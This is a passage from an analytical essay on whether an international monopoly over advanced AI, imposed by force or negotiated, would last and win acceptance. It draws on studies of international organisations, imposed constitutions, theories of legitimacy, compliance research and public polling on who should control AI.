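The estimate in the first row is too uncertain to show that amendment clauses are useless. The 13 years in the last row is the age at which the model's estimated hazard ratio, e^(4.96 − 1.93 ln t), falls to 1, where t is the organisation's age in years. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that voting coalitions may need time to stabilise. For an AI monopoly, the dangerous early years could coincide with the arrival of superintelligence.

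*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) finds that shocks such as wars were a leading immediate cause of organisations' deaths, and that new, small or decentralised organisations were the most vulnerable. In 1936 Germany withdrew from the commissions that managed the Rhine, Elbe, Oder and Danube. Only the Rhine commission, then more than a century old, ever met again.

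*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports that an international organisation's risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, yet organisations tend to survive the withdrawal of the dominant state in their region. Many such states return, often after reforms. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, and reports a much lower death rate among major organisations than among minor ones. An AI monopoly would probably count as major, but it could hardly wait years for its leading developer to return.

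### How the setting can mislead

States often impose terms where agreement was already unlikely. An imposed arrangement may therefore fail early because of those conditions, and would have failed just as early if the parties had negotiated it. Statisticians call this a *selection effect*.

Suppose that every arrangement lasts ten years in a hostile setting and 30 years in a friendly one, whatever its founding route. If 80 percent of imposed arrangements but only 20 percent of negotiated ones begin in hostile settings, their average lives are

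0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 years for imposed ones, and

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 years for negotiated ones.

The 12-year gap appears even though the founding route has no effect.

The occupation constitutions are open to this objection. Elkins and colleagues estimate that defeat in war raises the chance of a new constitution by about 50 percent, whether or not an occupation follows. Some of these constitutions may therefore have ended early because their countries were in turmoil. The 13-year figure comes from a simple comparison that doesn't adjust for such differences, although Elkins and colleagues say the general pattern is much the same in more detailed models.

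Downes does more to deal with the problem. He matches countries that had a regime change with otherwise similar countries that did not. Matching only accounts for measured differences, so he also compares successful regime changes with failed attempts. Foreign powers tried to overthrow the government in both groups, which removes part of the selection effect. The comparison is still imperfect, because attempts may fail precisely where the government and army are strongest.

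Monten and Downes also tried to allow for democracies choosing to intervene in particular kinds of country. Fortna checked whether strong agreements had followed easier wars and found that, if anything, they followed harder ones. Her research on peacekeeping after civil wars shows how much such selection can matter. Peacekeepers seemed to make little difference in the raw figures because they had been going to the most difficult conflicts. After adjusting for that, she found that they substantially reduced the risk of another war.

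The studies of international organisations adjust for factors such as an organisation's region and purpose. They don't explain why states gave some organisations more members or staff, and Debre and Dijkstra claim only to have found a relationship.

Selection bias can also make imposition look better than it is. Leaders can dictate terms mainly where they have won, so data on peace after victory leave out those who tried to dominate and lost. A government deciding whether to seek an AI monopoly by force would have to count those failures too.

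### When the enforcer doesn't leave

Imposed constitutions and governments have often ended when people revolted, when the country broke away from its sponsor or when the foreign power lost interest. Washington Monthly's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* (2011) quotes Downes's view that interveners often lack the will to stay indefinitely when they face violent resistance, and that this encourages their opponents. An AI monopoly with cheap surveillance and a decisive lead might not face revolts or countries breaking away, and it might need so few soldiers that voters at home never tired of keeping them there.

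The Soviet bloc is the nearest precedent. Poland's 1952 constitution lasted 40 years, but only three of them came after what Elkins and colleagues count as the end of the Soviet occupation. How a sponsor exercises control also seems to matter. In *The Durability of Client Regimes*, Casey (2020) found that Western sponsorship did not lengthen the survival of client dictatorships between 1946 and 2010, while Soviet support reduced their risk of a coup. The Soviet Union helped its clients place party officials and secret police inside their armies. A monopoly that ran other countries' security systems with its own AI could have much closer control.

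AI could greatly extend the life of an imposed order. Suppose such an order has a 2 percent chance each year of ending through revolt, and a 1 percent chance of ending through each of three other causes: exit, the leader's loss of interest, and a split among the rulers. The total risk is about 5 percent a year, which gives an expected life of about 20 years. If AI removed every risk except the split, the expected life would rise to about 100 years, and the historical average would be a very poor guide to how long the order would last.

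The remaining risk might rise above 1 percent, because control of the monopoly would be an enormous prize for anyone close enough to seize it. But a violent start doesn't necessarily make a ruler insecure. Sudduth and Bell's *The Rise Predicts the Fall* found that some dictators who took power irregularly were safer from most threats of removal.

Even a permanent enforcer might not keep its original terms in place. The Soviet occupation kept Moscow's allies in power in Afghanistan, but the country adopted four constitutions between 1979 and 1987.

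## Whether acceptance depends on origin or on results

An imposed monopoly that used AI to enforce its rules might last a long time without anyone believing it had a right to rule. Its leaders could still want people to believe this, because people who accept an institution need less monitoring and less payment to comply. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, describe two accounts of how institutions earn acceptance. People judge an institution by how it was founded and how it makes decisions in the procedural account, and by its effects in the performance account. Evidence about procedure is only partly relevant to the founding routes, because a fairly negotiated body can make decisions unfairly and an imposed one can later become more open.

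### A standard for the right to rule

Buchanan and Keohane combine the two accounts in their standard for normative legitimacy. They argue that the consent of states is not enough, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on. They also reject requiring every state to consent, since that would let tyrannies veto valuable institutions. Defenders of universal consent say it protects weak states, but Buchanan and Keohane reply that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from powerful states dominating them from within.

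They give more weight to democracies that respect their citizens' rights. They presume that a global institution is illegitimate without these states' ongoing consent, which governments might express by periodically reaffirming the treaty. But even this consent isn't sufficient. A weak democracy joins the World Trade Organization (WTO) partly because staying out would be so costly, and they call such participation "hardly voluntary".

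An institution should also pass three tests of its conduct. It must not persist in violating basic human rights. There should be no feasible alternative that would provide much greater benefits and be reasonably easy to switch to. And it must not flagrantly depart from its own procedures and goals. An institution that fails one test might still be legitimate if the alternatives were bad enough. It must also give outsiders the information they need to check whether it passes these tests and to challenge its goals.

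By this standard, China's signature would add little to an AI monopoly's right to rule, however much it helped the monopoly work. MacAskill's nine founding countries are all democracies, but most of the world's democracies would initially be outside the project. An imposed monopoly would face a strong presumption of illegitimacy from the start.

Buchanan and Keohane meant their minimal standards for bodies like the WTO, which need states' consent for their major actions and don't try to monopolise force. In *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, Scherz argues that such standards are too weak for more powerful institutions, and that they should become stricter as an institution gains power over people's ability to run their own lives. That power depends on how many issues the institution's rules cover, how sensitive those issues are, whether the rules bind people directly or only through their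 governments, and what effects the rules have.

To be legitimate, the International Telecommunication Union, which mostly coordinates technical matters, needs little more than respect for human rights and the consent of democratic states. The European Union, whose law applies directly to individuals, must also actively protect human rights, answer to representatives of democratic states, and let both individuals and states participate. An AI monopoly that set training limits for governments to enforce might fall between the two. The people under its rules would then need ways to contest them and a part in deliberating over them. If it ran the world's most powerful AI itself, it would have to meet the strictest requirements, and giving people a generous share of its profits would not replace letting them participate.

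Other philosophers weigh origin and results differently. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even without democracy or a free and fair agreement. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, Christiano (2015) defends state consent because states are still the main way people hold international bodies to account. But he requires fair negotiation, which excludes pressure based on large differences in economic or military power. A treaty signed under threat of losing access to chips would probably fail that test.

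### What survey experiments show

In late 2016, Dellmuth and colleagues tested the two accounts of public acceptance by surveying 1,586 people in Germany, 1,393 in the United States, 1,384 in South Africa and 1,358 in the Philippines. Some respondents read a short favourable description of the UN or the IMF, then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. One description, for example, said that the UN held its meetings about military conflicts in public. A control group rated their confidence without reading anything.

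| What the description said about the organisation | Account it tests | Rise in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---:|
| It strengthens democracy within countries | Performance | 0.528 |
| It makes decisions efficiently | Procedure | 0.460 |
| It makes decisions openly | Procedure | 0.425 |
| It spreads benefits equally | Performance | 0.383 |
| It solves problems effectively | Performance | 0.368 |
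| It gives members an equal say | Procedure | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant. The performance descriptions raised confidence by an average of 0.43 points and the procedural ones by 0.38, so neither clearly mattered more. The ranking in the table is also uncertain, because the published tests compare each description only with the control group.

Five of the six descriptions raised confidence in the IMF. Only the two about openness and domestic democracy raised confidence in the UN's work on military conflict, and none raised confidence in its work on climate change. One explanation Dellmuth and colleagues offer is that people demand more of institutions with more authority. If so, people would judge an AI monopoly on many grounds at once, and good results would not make up for failing on the others.

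An equal say, which smaller countries have fought for in many international bodies, had the smallest effect. Shared benefits and solved problems, the two results that an imposed monopoly could most easily advertise, each added less than 0.4 points. But a single sentence is a weak stimulus, and years of visible benefits could have a much larger effect. The experiment also didn't test how much a bad origin reduces acceptance, since no participant read that a powerful state had imposed the organisation. People tend to react more strongly to bad news than to good, so that reduction could be larger than any effect in the table.

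### Fair procedure and compliance

The psychologist Tom Tyler connected confidence in authorities with obedience to the law in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and about half of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts were legitimate reported breaking the law less often. Their views of legitimacy depended more on whether they felt fairly treated than on whether they got the result they wanted.

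Later surveys in many countries have found the same association between fair treatment and legitimacy. But in a 2017 review, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that researchers had not established that fair treatment causes compliance, partly because law-abiding people may simply view the police more favourably. In 2022, David Weisburd and colleagues published a stronger test, in which they randomly assigned high-crime streets in three American cities to officers with or without intensive training in fair treatment. Crime was about 14 percent lower where the trained officers worked, but residents there were no more likely to regard the police as legitimate. Fair treatment may therefore improve behaviour without first making people see the police as legitimate, which is the mechanism Tyler proposed.

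The political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues challenged the importance of procedure more directly in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*. Across a large set of experiments, they found that people's willingness to accept a decision depended far more on whether they liked the outcome than on how the authorities had reached it. This is compatible with part of Tyler's finding, because someone can respect a court and still resent losing a case. But it suggests that a fair vote would do little to reconcile a country to losing something it valued highly.

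All this research is about individuals. A government has lawyers, intelligence agencies and rivals, so it may comply for quite different reasons than a driver at a police stop.

### Publics, members and outsiders

*Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2011) argues that what counts as legitimate depends partly on which communities have to accept an institution's authority. An AI monopoly would have at least three such audiences: the public, member governments and outside governments. These audiences might apply different tests because, according to Scherz's theory, those under an institution's rules need a reason to obey them, while outsiders need only a reason not to interfere.

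The three audiences disagreed about the International Criminal Court's case against Uhuru Kenyatta. The court charged him over the violence that followed Kenya's 2007 election, and he became president in 2013. That September Kenya's parliament voted to leave the court, though Kenya never did. In polls that autumn, most Kenyans wanted him to attend his trial. Many other African governments turned against the court, and Dellmuth and colleagues trace this to a belief that it held African leaders to a different standard from everyone else. The United States, which has never joined the court, had supported some of its work in Africa, but in 2020 it imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor over an investigation that could have reached American forces in Afghanistan.

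African states had helped negotiate the court's treaty and were its largest regional group of members, but their consent at the founding did not keep them loyal once they thought the court was treating them unfairly. Popular support for the court did not ensure cooperation either, because governments decide whether to hand over suspects.

An AI monopoly could face a similar split. Cheap medicines might make it popular in a country whose government resented having no control over it. A rival government might care mainly about its own survival, so the monopoly's popularity elsewhere would give that government little reason to call off sabotage.

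### Who people want to control advanced AI

Researchers have begun to survey the public about control of AI, mostly in the United States. In March and April 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). The most common answer was "none of the above", followed by multinational partnerships and public-private partnerships. More than half of those who chose a specific option chose one of these two. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

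Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as no opinion, although some respondents who chose it may have distrusted every option. The odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23 percent higher for each extra point of importance that respondents gave to monitoring AI on a ten-point scale. People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

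Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 42 percent of Americans wanted their country to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with a few of its closest allies, and 14 percent alone. The broad coalition was the choice of 58 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans. Respondents therefore favoured a coalition over going it alone, but a coalition of friendly countries would exclude China.

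Americans' support for international coordination on AI drops sharply when a question makes the loss of American control explicit, according to Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. In its *AI Governance*, Americans preferred international coordination on AGI to keeping full national control of their country's AI trajectory by only 49 to 41 percent. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that the survey reached 2,036 people online in late January and early February.

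Americans look more favourably on international bodies when the question concerns expertise or a narrow ban. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine how advanced AI is developed. International scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies a very close second and AI companies fourth. The University of Maryland found that 74 percent of respondents, after considering arguments on both sides, supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 percent in 2024. Accepting a ban on one kind of weapon is a much smaller concession for a country than giving up its frontier AI.

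Surveys in other countries have mostly asked which existing powers people trust. In a 25-country study reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Which major power can best control future of AI*, the European Union ranked highest, with roughly half of respondents trusting it to manage AI responsibly. The EU has strict AI rules but no company among the frontier leaders. Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a 2026 report. In 11 of them, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. But people did not trust China most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. A leader in AI could not count on technical success to make foreigners accept its rule.

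Comparable polling in China on who should control advanced AI is scarce, so nobody can say whether the Chinese public would accept an American-led coalition, a joint body or only a national project. American respondents may not hold firm views, because most have never had to think about an AI monopoly, and small changes in a question's wording change their answers considerably.

### Whether benefits could buy acceptance

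West Germany is the most encouraging case for a leader that hopes to impose its rule first and win people over later. Asked in 1951 when in the century their country had been best off, about 2 percent of West Germans chose the present. By 1963, after a decade of rapid growth, about 60 percent did. The question measured satisfaction more than belief in the government's right to rule, but the change suggests that good results can overcome a very bad start.

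West Germans also gained power over their own affairs during those years. They could vote their government out, read a free press and, after 1955, live largely without Allied supervision. The case would support the idea that benefits alone can win acceptance only if people had become equally content while foreigners still governed them.

Support that survived a cut in payments would be better evidence for the claim. If people backed the monopoly only while it paid them, it would have bought their compliance and would have to keep paying for it. Support would also be stronger evidence if it came from people who could hear the monopoly's critics and from countries that could leave without serious harm.

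An imposed monopoly might never meet those conditions. Studies of authoritarian countries show how misleading stated approval can be when people are afraid. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported in 2024 that more than 90 percent of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but that support was between 50 and 70 percent in a *list experiment*, which hides individual answers. In a list experiment, one group sees a list of harmless statements, another sees the same list plus the sensitive one, and everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the groups average 2.0 and 2.6 statements, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive one.

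Fear doesn't always distort answers so much. Timothy Frye and colleagues ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 percent, within ten points of the figure from direct questions. But list experiments only test whether people are sincere, and someone who hears only good news about a ruler can approve sincerely while being badly misinformed.

A short calculation shows how control over what people hear and dare to say weakens approval as evidence. Suppose that half the population would accept the monopoly if well informed and free to reject it, and half would not. Let *a* be the chance that someone in the first half tells a pollster they approve, and *b* the chance for someone in the second half. Among those who say they approve, the share who would accept it under free conditions is

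a / (a + b).

In an open society, *a* might be 0.9 and *b* 0.2, which would make the share 82 percent. If fear and one-sided news raised *a* to 0.95 and *b* to 0.85, the share would fall to 53 percent. The monopoly's approval rating would rise from 55 to 90 percent, but an observer could infer almost nothing from it about who accepted the monopoly.

AI could make this problem worse than it is for any existing government. People might get their news, advice and even their arguments against the monopoly from its own models. Small biases in the answers could raise approval without visible censorship.

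Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong. An AI monopoly could justify some secrecy, because publishing model weights could arm its enemies. But that danger wouldn't justify hiding its votes, accounts, reasons for major decisions, or instructions to its models about how to discuss the monopoly. Independent inspectors could examine the secret parts without publishing them.

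The lack of an alternative is harder to repair. Buchanan and Keohane ask whether a feasible alternative would bring much greater benefits, but a monopoly that had shut down every rival project could pass that test because no feasible alternative remained. Scherz's version has a similar weakness, since it counts only alternatives that someone could very probably bring about. It would be fairer to compare the monopoly with the institutions that might exist if it had not suppressed them, although nobody could observe how well those would have worked.
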